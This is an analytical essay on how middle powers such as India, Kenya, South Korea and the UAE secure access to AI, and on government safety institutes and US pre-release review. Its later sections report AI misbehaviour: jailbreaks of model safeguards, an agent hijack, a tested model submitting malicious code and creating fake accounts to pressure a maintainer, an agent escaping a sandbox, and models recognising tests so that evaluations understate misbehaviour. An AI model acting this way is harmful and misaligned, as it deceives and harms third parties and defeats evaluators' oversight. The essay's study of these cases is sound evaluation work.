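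On 16 November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for customers on machines in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that six of its eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own. The Chinese models included versions of DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reported that many Indians were angry that a company the government had backed to build a sovereign model was reselling models from a rival country. The government denied that Sarvam had misused government support, and Sarvam said the service ran on chips it had bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

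Bordoloi defends the service as a way for Sarvam to earn money while it does harder research. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, put more of the blame on the government, which they think picked champions without building an industry around them. Both explanations are plausible, because Sarvam's customers presumably wanted the Chinese models. But a company's catalogue doesn't show which models Indian systems run on, and many Indian firms buy American services instead, so six out of eight probably overstates India's overall reliance on Chinese models.

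It is a fair guide to the best open models, however. India has also cut off Chinese technology before. After a deadly border clash in June 2020, the government banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps within weeks. Another clash could make Chinese models just as unwelcome, even if they ran on Indian machines and sent no data to China. The US government might also make access to American chips depend on giving up Chinese models.

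American companies' experience gives some idea of how difficult switching would be. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes an investigation by two US House committees. The delivery company DoorDash told them that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months. The coding company Cursor built its flagship model on a Chinese one and was considering phasing out Chinese open models because of "geopolitical risk". Indian firms would probably also find simple uses easy to move and heavily customised products slow and expensive to rebuild.

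They would also need something to switch to. American and European companies release open models, but the best of them trail the Chinese ones. American paid services are better, but the June 2026 cut-off showed that Washington can withdraw them. *Let's make China work for us, securely* therefore argues that a Chinese model on Indian hardware may leave India more independent than an American service. That is right about a model India already has, but less convincing about the next version, which a Chinese company, or Beijing, can decide not to release.

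Using several suppliers, one of the approaches that Chatham House recommends to middle powers, would help India if it lost access to Chinese models or if Washington restricted the best American ones. If both happened in the same year, India would have to rely on models it had already downloaded, weaker Western open models and its own. India could try to prevent this by bargaining. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that experts at a June 2026 workshop thought deals trading frontier access for safety commitments were most viable with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data. But they also thought a country might be able to use this leverage only once, because its suppliers would then look elsewhere.

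### If automation erodes service exports

India's technology sector employs over six million people, and its annual revenue was expected to pass $280 billion, according to official figures in AI Spectrum India's *India accelerates AI growth with 38000 GPUs under IndiaAI Mission*. Most of that money comes from foreign clients who pay Indian firms to write software, run back offices and answer customer calls. India buys far more goods abroad than it sells, and its service exports cover much of the difference, including the cost of imported chips.

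Airbnb's use of Qwen should worry India. The company told the House committees that one customised version runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls daily. Foreign companies have hired Indian call centres for work like this since the 1990s. The cheap, capable open models that India's plan depends on are also available to its foreign clients, so India's export business could suffer most if the plan's main assumption proves correct.

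The damage would depend on how clients respond to lower prices. Suppose AI halves the hours an Indian firm needs for each project, and competition forces the firm to cut its price by 40%. If clients order no more work, revenue falls by 40%. If they order two-thirds more, revenue stays the same, but the firm needs a sixth fewer workers. Cheaper software could well create that much new demand, and clients will need help fitting AI into old, badly documented systems, which Indian firms know well. Still, a 10% fall in the sector's revenue would cost India about $28 billion a year, roughly 25 times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget.

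The official figures describe a growing industry, so this is a forecast. But the committee wrote that wide adoption could raise productivity and create jobs, without saying what would happen if the productivity gains went to foreign clients. It did ask India's AI Safety Institute to forecast AI's effects on labour, but it left scenario planning, the natural place to consider a collapse in exports, to the last stage of its action plan. Bordoloi wants India to repeat its success in the internet era by selling services instead of building frontier models, but services are the business most exposed to automation.

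Adopting AI at home would still be valuable even then. Six million people are only about 1% of Indian workers, and better advice for farmers or faster diagnosis in rural clinics does not depend on American clients. But those gains would be in rupees, and India would still need dollars to buy the chips.

### Kenya, with less money to hedge

In March 2025, Kenya published a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, built around digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Like India's government, Kenya's hopes that local data and languages will let Kenyans make something useful out of a technology invented elsewhere. Kenya also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Munga writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that for African developers, the choice between American and Chinese models is a practical matter of affordability, access and agency.

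If Kenya spent the same share of its economy on AI as India does through its mission, it would have roughly $35 million. That might buy a thousand high-end chips, with nothing left for electricity or staff. Kenya could not pay 20 teams to build models, and it has no market of India's size to offer in return for access. Experts at the Stanford workshop found it unclear what leverage such countries have. Charities have begun to arrange deals between American laboratories and poorer countries for particular uses, but they cannot promise that the US government will keep allowing these deals.

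Kenya therefore depends more than India does on the same assumption that cheap models will be available. If a Chinese company stopped releasing models, India could fall back on Sarvam, while Kenya would have to keep using old copies or pay a foreign service. Kenya is also trying to expand its outsourcing industry, in which workers label data and moderate content for foreign technology companies, and AI could take over that work before the industry grows close to the size of India's.

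Kenya can still afford a few precautions. Storing copies of good open models costs almost nothing, and the government could require suppliers to build public services that work with more than one model. It could also share computing power with its neighbours, so that a clinic's software could keep running if a foreign company closed the clinic's account.

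## South Korea and the United Arab Emirates: making themselves needed

Unlike India and Kenya, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates sell much that AI developers could not do without, and their governments have built AI strategies around it. Korean companies make most of the fast memory in AI servers, and the Emirates offer electricity, land and capital for data centres.

Both governments assume that developers of frontier models will keep needing chips, power and money from abroad, and that countries that supply these will get access to the best AI in return. The need was clear in 2026, when data centres bought memory chips faster than factories could make them. There is much less evidence that suppliers get access in return.

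### Korean memory and a Korean model

President Lee Jae Myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. In late November 2026, at the groundbreaking of a data centre in Gangwon province, he pledged to mobilise all government resources for the race, according to IANS's *Lee vows all-out efforts to lead global AI race* (2026). Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential council on AI strategy day to day, also wants Korea to be an "irreplaceable" part of the AI supply chain, as 안 (2026) reports in *하정우 국가AI전략위 부위원장 "AI 3대 강국 위해 국가 역량 총결집*. The council backs three "megaprojects", in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that runs robots and other machines).

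A country can rank third in AI without a frontier laboratory. A 2024 index cited by Chatham House placed Singapore, which has none, third of 83 countries and South Korea sixth. Being irreplaceable would do more for South Korea's security than ranking third, and its best claim to that is its memory chips.

A processor running a large model can calculate faster than ordinary memory can feed it data. AI servers therefore use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it in large quantities, and the two Korean firms had roughly four-fifths of the market in 2025. By October of that year, SK Hynix had already sold its entire 2026 output. The shortage has since raised the price of phones and laptops, because the same companies make the memory for those too.

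The government also wants a Korean model. In 2025 it started a knockout contest among domestic developers, and it will choose two finalists from the remaining three teams by the end of 2026. The original prize for each finalist was 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a much larger project that officials announced in October. The state will invest 4.7 trillion won in exchange for shares, mostly to provide 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors, and companies will have to match the money. The contestants had told officials that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources.

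Korea's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. This is ambitious but not absurd, since DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on about 2,000 older Nvidia chips. Competing with the leading American developers would be much harder. Even if each new processor did the work of four from the previous generation, Korea would have little more than 1% of the computing power that Leicht thinks a serious attempt at the frontier requires.

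The project also falls short of "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part depends on a foreign company, because it relies on Nvidia's processors. According to Chatham House, Korea's lead strategist sought that kind of sovereignty when the government announced a $75 billion AI plan in 2025. The model makes more sense as a hedge against American export controls. In Nam (2026), *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, Ha cites the American order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June and warns that such controls could return at any time.

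Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds little to the country's bargaining power because its rules are so light that relaxing them would be a small concession. Developers have to label AI-generated content, manage risks in sensitive uses such as health care and lending, and take safety measures for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year. These rules suit a country that wants American companies to build there.

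### Emirati power and American conditions

The United Arab Emirates wants to export intelligence instead of energy. *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) reports that Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, described the plan that way at a Dubai conference in October. The oil state would use its energy at home to run AI models and sell the results abroad. It has cheap electricity, ample public money and a government that can approve a large site quickly.

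G42 is building Stargate UAE, a cluster for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. It will draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The cluster is one-fifth of a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

The campus depends on chips that the United States can refuse to supply. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Washington extended its chip restrictions to the Emirates in 2023, fearing that China would obtain the chips through intermediaries. G42 then cut ties with the Chinese company Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 built American-specified monitoring into its data centres in February 2026 and has since held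 exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

In return the Emirates got unusually good terms. A US rule that took effect on 10 July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets these recipients have advanced AI chips in the country without individual licences:

| Recipient | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | No licence and no end date; state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
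| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027, unless the US renews the approval |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | No licence and no end date |
| Anyone else | A licence, or a successful request to join the list |

G42 and Core42 will have to reapply if they have not "become U.S. companies" by April. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule doesn't define the phrase. The firm expects the arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states. The Emirates also have to match their investments in data centres at home with investments in American ones, according to the Commerce Department's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

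The best evidence that the strategy works is that in three years the Emirates went from a suspected back door for China to a member of a group of favoured countries that includes NATO allies but not Israel or Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the Emirates is the only member of the group outside the international export-control agreements.

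Something other than chips and power may explain the UAE's generous terms, however. American officials credited Emirati help during the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. Senator Elizabeth Warren points out that the royal behind G42 secretly bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and a Senate Banking Committee document raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Relations were already improving before that investment, as the Microsoft deal and a defence partnership both date from Biden's presidency. But if personal ties explain the terms, a later president could easily withdraw them, and a poorer or less well-connected country shouldn't expect the same.

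### What gives a supplier leverage

How much a supplier can demand depends on what it can withhold, how soon that would hurt the buyer, and whether the buyer could find a replacement. The Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, is strongest on all three. Chipmakers need new machines to expand, and they need ASML's parts and engineers to maintain the machines they already have. China's substitute is still a laboratory prototype.

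The Netherlands has never let ASML sell one of these machines to China. But the Dutch acted under heavy American pressure, and they did not make guaranteed access to American AI a condition, or get it. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026, Dutch users lost it along with everyone else. The episode is weak evidence of what the Dutch could have got, but it does show that a country has to negotiate over a chokepoint to benefit from it.

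| What a supplier could withhold | How soon it would hurt | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | New factories would stall first; existing ones would suffer as parts wore out | None, probably for years |
| Korean high-bandwidth memory | Within months, as stocks ran out | Micron, but it could not fill the gap without new factories |
| Gulf electricity and sites | At once for models running there, otherwise as planned sites failed to open | Other countries and the US itself, more slowly |
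| Gulf capital | Gradually | Other investors, perhaps at a higher price |

Korean memory chips give Seoul almost as much leverage as the Dutch get from their chipmaking machines, but using it would be painful. Chips earned the country about $170 billion in 2025, roughly a quarter of its exports. Withholding a third of those chips would cost nearly $5 billion a month, more than the state's entire investment in the new frontier project. The memory belongs to Samsung and SK Hynix, so the government would also have to order them to break contracts with their best customers.

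During a memory shortage, a supplier can favour some buyers without refusing any. Seoul could encourage its companies to give the best delivery dates to developers that promise to keep serving Korea. Washington would find this gentler method harder to punish than an embargo, and American developers would have a reason to lobby for Korea.

So far the memory shortage has not protected Korea from losing access. SK Hynix had already sold its whole year's output by June 2026, yet the American order covered Korean users along with all other foreigners. However, officials in Washington wrote the order in haste, and Korea had no agreement for them to consider.

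### Useful in almost every future?

Winter-Levy and colleagues at Carnegie recommend supply-chain leverage because they think it is valuable in almost all of the four possible worlds in the grid discussed earlier. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, Leicht similarly advised countries to find a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build economic and foreign policy around it.

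His *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is more cautious. If both superpowers restrict access to their best models, an important place in the supply chain helps a country join the trusted group that gets access. If they sell AI freely, that place helps the country earn the money to buy it. But the United States might restrict its models while China gives away slightly weaker ones, and then even a country with an important place in the supply chain would have to choose a patron.

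The argument for leverage also assumes that the leverage will last. Reed, summarising his interview with Leicht, calls leverage an imperfect fix because the United States would still hold more of it and would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut suppliers out. That is already American policy. In January 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told memory makers to build in America or face a 100% tariff. Micron is building factories in Idaho and New York, and SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory.

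The shortage speeds this up, because the high prices that make Korean memory more valuable today also pay for the factories that will compete with it. Those factories take years to build, so Korea's bargaining position is probably strongest now. The Emirates have a similar problem, because their matching investments help pay for American data centres that could make their own unnecessary.

South Korea and the Emirates also depend on the United States. Korean memory factories use American equipment, which let Washington apply its export rules to their products in December 2024, when it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to bring tools into their factories in China, and Washington now grants it a year at a time. About 28,500 American troops help defend South Korea against North Korea. The Emirates rely on American chips for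 their data centres and on American help against Iran, whose missiles can reach them. Either country could hurt American AI companies, but the United States could do more damage in return.

Carrying out a threat to cut off supplies can also weaken it, because buyers find alternatives. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. Korean companies found other suppliers and developed their own substitutes, and by 2022 the country was buying over 80% less Japanese hydrogen fluoride by value than in 2018. Japan lifted the controls the following year, but much of the business had gone. The same may now be happening with American AI models. The June order lasted less than three weeks, but Ha was still using it in August to argue for Korean models. A plan for a much larger Korean model followed in October,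 though officials also gave the growing scale of their rivals as a reason.

A fall in demand would be a different kind of failure. If demand collapsed because AI proved disappointing, Korea and the Emirates would lose a lot of money, but access to frontier models would matter less too. The memory business is prone to gluts, and in the last one, in 2023, SK Hynix and Samsung's chip division together lost more than 20 trillion won. Semafor reports that Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN says customers have already taken all the capacity in its existing data centres and those under construction. That is encouraging for the Gulf, although HUMAIN has a commercial interest in saying so.

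The danger for South Korea and the United Arab Emirates is that AI becomes more important but no longer depends on what they supply, so they lose their leverage. Better engineering might cut the memory each task requires, or new American power plants might remove the reason to build data centers in the desert. Korea would still have its own model and a large manufacturing industry that could use it, but the Emirates would have data centers full of American processors, which lose value quickly.

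### Choosing a side, or bargaining with it

Chatham House says middle powers can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share resources with other countries, or hedge by combining suppliers. Its examples are the Netherlands and Taiwan for specialisation, the EU for sharing, and Japan and Singapore for hedging. It presents the Emirates as an example of alignment from a position of strength. South Korea does not fit neatly into any of the four categories, since it specialises in memory chips, relies on its alliance with the United States and is building its own AI model.

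Each route has drawbacks. Countries that specialise have to guess which part of the supply chain will matter in the 2030s, and they can lose it to a foreign buyer, as Britain did when Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Pooling resources takes trust and discipline, though Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve real technological choice only by acting together. Countries that hedge need the skill to run several systems at once, and may make all their suppliers suspicious. Countries that align with one superpower get speed and good access, but have few alternatives if its priorities change. Chatham House calls alignment "a bet that one superpower will remain both willing and able".

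Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, recommends that middle powers make that bet openly and ask for something in return. It assumes that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and that American companies will probably win but China might, so the United States needs its allies' chips, equipment and diplomatic support. Forethought argues that those allies should help, but insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. They should also host data centres, buy shares in the developers and adopt AI widely, so that the United States would lose a lot by cutting them off.

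Chatham House proposes putting the terms of alignment into a formal agreement, including the conditions for suspending it, and having the junior partner keep enough expertise to leave. Forethought doubts that promises are enough. It wants allies to be ready to sell their chips and equipment to China if the United States denies them access, and at a later stage to demand a means of disabling American data centres. Its last safeguard is a superintelligence designed to refuse to help either superpower crush smaller countries. Forethought acknowledges that making this refusal binding would require the United States to give an AI permanent power, and that other countries would struggle to verify that it had done so.

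The Emirates have already tried much of this plan. They host data centres, invest heavily in America and supported it against Iran, and they have received chips, though for G42 only until April. But they lack an alternative supplier. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* says some experts in Washington saw the country as a "swing state" that American chips could win over from China. That gave Abu Dhabi something to bargain with, but the deal required G42 to drop Huawei, and the company has had less to offer at each negotiation since. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that by 2025 the company had little room to negotiate because its security already met industry standards.

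This is a serious problem for Forethought's plan, which relies on allies being able to turn to China if the United States cuts off their access. The United States may demand that they give up that option in exchange for access. South Korea's threat to turn to China is barely believable anyway, because China is North Korea's ally. Japan and the Netherlands could make the threat slightly more convincingly, but doing so would greatly weaken their security.

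A narrower bargain looks more achievable. Korea could offer American developers priority deliveries of memory for several years in exchange for guarantees like those that would suit Britain, such as notice before any cut-off. Both sides would gain, so neither would have to threaten the other. Korea would do best to ask while memory is still scarce, because each new American factory will weaken its bargaining position.

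## Safety institutes: testing models before release

Governments that rely on a few foreign developers for AI also rely on them to learn what it can do. A safety institute lets officials test the models themselves. Britain set one up in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada followed within about a year. LawAI, a legal research organisation, reports that Germany has established one too. Staff try to get models to do dangerous things, such as breaking into a network or explaining how to make a pathogen, ideally before release. Almost none of these institutes can force a company to hand over a model.

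### What governments asked the institutes to do

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the institute's founding document. The institute would test advanced models, do safety research and share information, but it would not regulate companies or certify any model as safe. Developers provide their models voluntarily, as several leading companies agreed to do at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. In 2024 Labour promised a law setting binding requirements for the most powerful models, then postponed the bill. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, took bias and free speech out of its remit, and gave it a team on criminal misuse.

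The American institute began inside NIST, the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. It kept its voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and took on the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, also told CAISI to study whether Chinese frontier models repeat Communist Party talking points.

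China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which universities and state-backed laboratories launched in February 2025. It coordinates its members' research and represents China in talks abroad. Chinese regulators check models separately, through the registration system described earlier, and pay most attention to the models' output.

| Body | Set up | Size | Power over developers |
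|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Over 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | None |
| American CAISI | November 2023, renamed June 2025 | $10 million in its first year | None of its own |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No published budget | None known |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025, for the whole AI Act | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can impose fines and order withdrawals |
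| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | About 30 staff in 2025, with plans to grow | None |
| India AI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Work shared among universities | None |

Japan's institute has mostly written guides that companies can use to test their own systems. India's institute works on problems such as deepfakes and bias in Indian languages. Neither government expected its institute to inspect American models, so both institutes would lose little if American companies stopped sharing them.

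Nine countries and the EU held the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States chaired the network, and China and India were not founding members. By the middle of 2025 the members had run three rounds of joint tests, the last on AI agents. The first round used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. Testing a model that anyone can download lets members compare methods without having to reveal what they have learned about secret models. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

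### What testing has achieved

By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, estimated that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from under 9% in late 2023. The report also measured how long experts needed to find a general method of getting past a model's safeguards against biological misuse. It took them ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The testers still found such a method for every system they examined.

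Some tests led to repairs. In 2025 CAISI's staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. OpenAI's staff had already looked for flaws and missed these, though they might have found them eventually.

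The British institute published its own assessment of Mythos within days of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026. Mythos had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Ministers and banks could therefore read a government's account of the danger as well as the developer's. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models and some on versions with weaker safeguards, which show more of what a model can do.

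CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre was still tiny, had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing research, and had staff reporting to the White House. Congress may put CAISI into law and authorise its funding through a bill that a House committee approved in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

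### The American review, step by step

Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a separate process, in consultation with NIST and others. The order does not mention CAISI.

The process starts with classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose which partners get early access, so that hospitals, banks and power companies can repair their systems first.

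The 30 days come before release to partners, and the order sets no period between that release and the public one. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says the draft Trump rejected in May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14.

Every concession by a company is voluntary on paper. The order also says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the order could not have authorised either one, because the president invoked no statute that would allow it.

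White House officials finished the voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but had not disclosed its text, testing measures or start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day they told a handful of companies that they would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

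Five companies had testing agreements with CAISI by May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and xAI as new signatories, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which had updated agreements dating from 2024. By October, Curi reports, the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tests are classified for a good reason, since a published hacking exam would help both criminals and developers who wanted to pass it. But outsiders then cannot tell whether the threshold makes sense. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes the criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

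### Is it a licence?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the process is "voluntary" in name only. It cites the cut-off of Anthropic's models in June, ten days after the order, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held back at the government's request until the administration reportedly approved its release on 8 July. After seeing Anthropic's models cut off, other companies will probably treat government requests as mandatory.

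Critics on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the programme a de facto preapproval regime on the day OpenAI limited its release. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected for a different reason, warning that the country would abandon its strategy for winning the AI race "at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

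In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a report that lists of early-access partners now needed explicit government approval, along with an administration official's reply that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-operated but told staff that limited release was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

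The critics are right about the effect, at least for the three companies whose models officials have reviewed. In one respect the arrangement is harsher than a licence, because an ordinary licensing law sets out the requirements, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal, while a company that receives an informal request has none of these. Courts might well strike down a compulsory scheme, but a company would have to sue, and few would want to sue the government that decides on their next model. The Center for American Progress worries particularly about abuse. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

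The review has not held models back for long, since GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch. But because the review's rules are unpublished, it could go from mild to strict without any announcement. The lack of information is a more immediate problem for smaller developers. Semafor reports that companies outside the August briefing may not opt in because they know too little about the review. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports critics' warning that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

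### Models the testers never see first

Officials who rely on agreements with five companies assume that those companies build the dangerous models. This has mostly been true, because the best open-weight models still trail the leading American ones by some months. By testing Mythos, a government learns roughly what anyone will soon be able to download without safeguards. This is a strong argument for pre-release testing, even if no Chinese company ever lets a Western institute see a model early.

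The institutes test foreign open models late. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, including a version of R1 that had been free to download since May. Using a common method of getting round safeguards, the testers got that version to comply with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The results were useful to companies choosing a model, but nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded. The US government's pre-release review would not have covered the model either, since it exempts open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) contrasts the scrutiny of Anthropic and OpenAI with Chinese models that "plough ahead".

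Too few American companies have also signed with CAISI. Nolan reports that in August Meta became the third major AI company to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Meta was not among the five companies that had signed with CAISI by May.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

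The model may have attacked because it took the exercise for a simulation. To check, the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and in some runs told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it. When the researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful, so either way its stated views were a poor guide to what it would do.

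To its credit, the institute published the serious failing its testers found, along with their own mistake in letting an unguarded model reach the open internet. But it had already tested Mythos 5 before the model's release, and American organisations were using the model again by the time of this test. The earlier tests, whatever they showed, did not lead anyone to prevent the incident.

Developers have had worse accidents in their own tests. Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* reports that an experimental OpenAI agent escaped a restricted environment and compromised Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models got into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Stronger models make realistic tests more dangerous. An institute can cut off internet access for safety, but it then learns less about how the model would behave if it could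 reach real targets.

### Models that suspect a test

When the British researchers ran the July scenario on newer Claude models, the models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may have become better at spotting a test. The attack rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Suppose one model misbehaves in 1% of runs, whether or not it detects a test. A second model detects tests 90% of the time and never misbehaves when it does, but it misbehaves in 10% of all other runs. Testers would record a 1% rate for both models. In real use, where there is no test to detect, the second model would misbehave ten times as often as the first.

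Researchers have some ways to tell such models apart. In 2025 Anthropic found that about 13% of the transcripts from one set of tests contained statements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it suspected it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse in some tests. This experiment requires access to a model's inner workings, which a company may be reluctant to give a foreign government. An institute that can only send questions to a model will therefore have the most trouble evaluating the models that are best at recognising tests.

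Testers can miss rare failures even when a model does not suspect it is being tested. If they run a scenario 1,000 times without a bad result, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.3%, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. A model that met such situations a million times a day could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. Thirty days of testing can fairly reliably establish that a model has a dangerous skill, because the model only has to show it once, but can establish much less about how often the model will misuse that skill on its own initiative.

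### Time to act on a result

Testing before release is useful only if most of the danger comes after release. Companies use their best models internally first, and the order's 30 days do not cover that period. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was an experimental system, so the harm came before any release that a government might have stopped. After these incidents, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold argued that voluntary reports had proven insufficient, and called for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into how companies use models internally. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. That requirement would meet part of Arnold's demand if officials enforce it.

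Governments also need a way to act on a bad test result. The British institute can advise the company and warn ministers. CAISI can do much the same, though its parent, the Commerce Department, has shown that it can take a model away by other means. The strongest action any government took in 2026, the June order against Anthropic, followed a tip from Amazon's chief executive, not an institute's test. Even an institute with good staff and good tests can be irrelevant to what officials decide.

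How much a month-long review matters depends on how fast models improve. In 2025 the British institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, the length grows about 9% during a 30-day review, so the test result is still mostly current. If it doubled every two months, it would grow about 41%, and the developer would already be using a noticeably stronger model than the one the government was still testing.

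### When one ally stops another

The British institute and its American counterpart agreed in 2024 to work together, and later that year they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In September 2026 the White House asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies".

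The request is defensible. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is a kind of weapon, and a government might reasonably want to patch its own networks before anyone else uses the model. But Britain has similar networks to patch, and it would have lost the same weeks that Washington was trying to gain.

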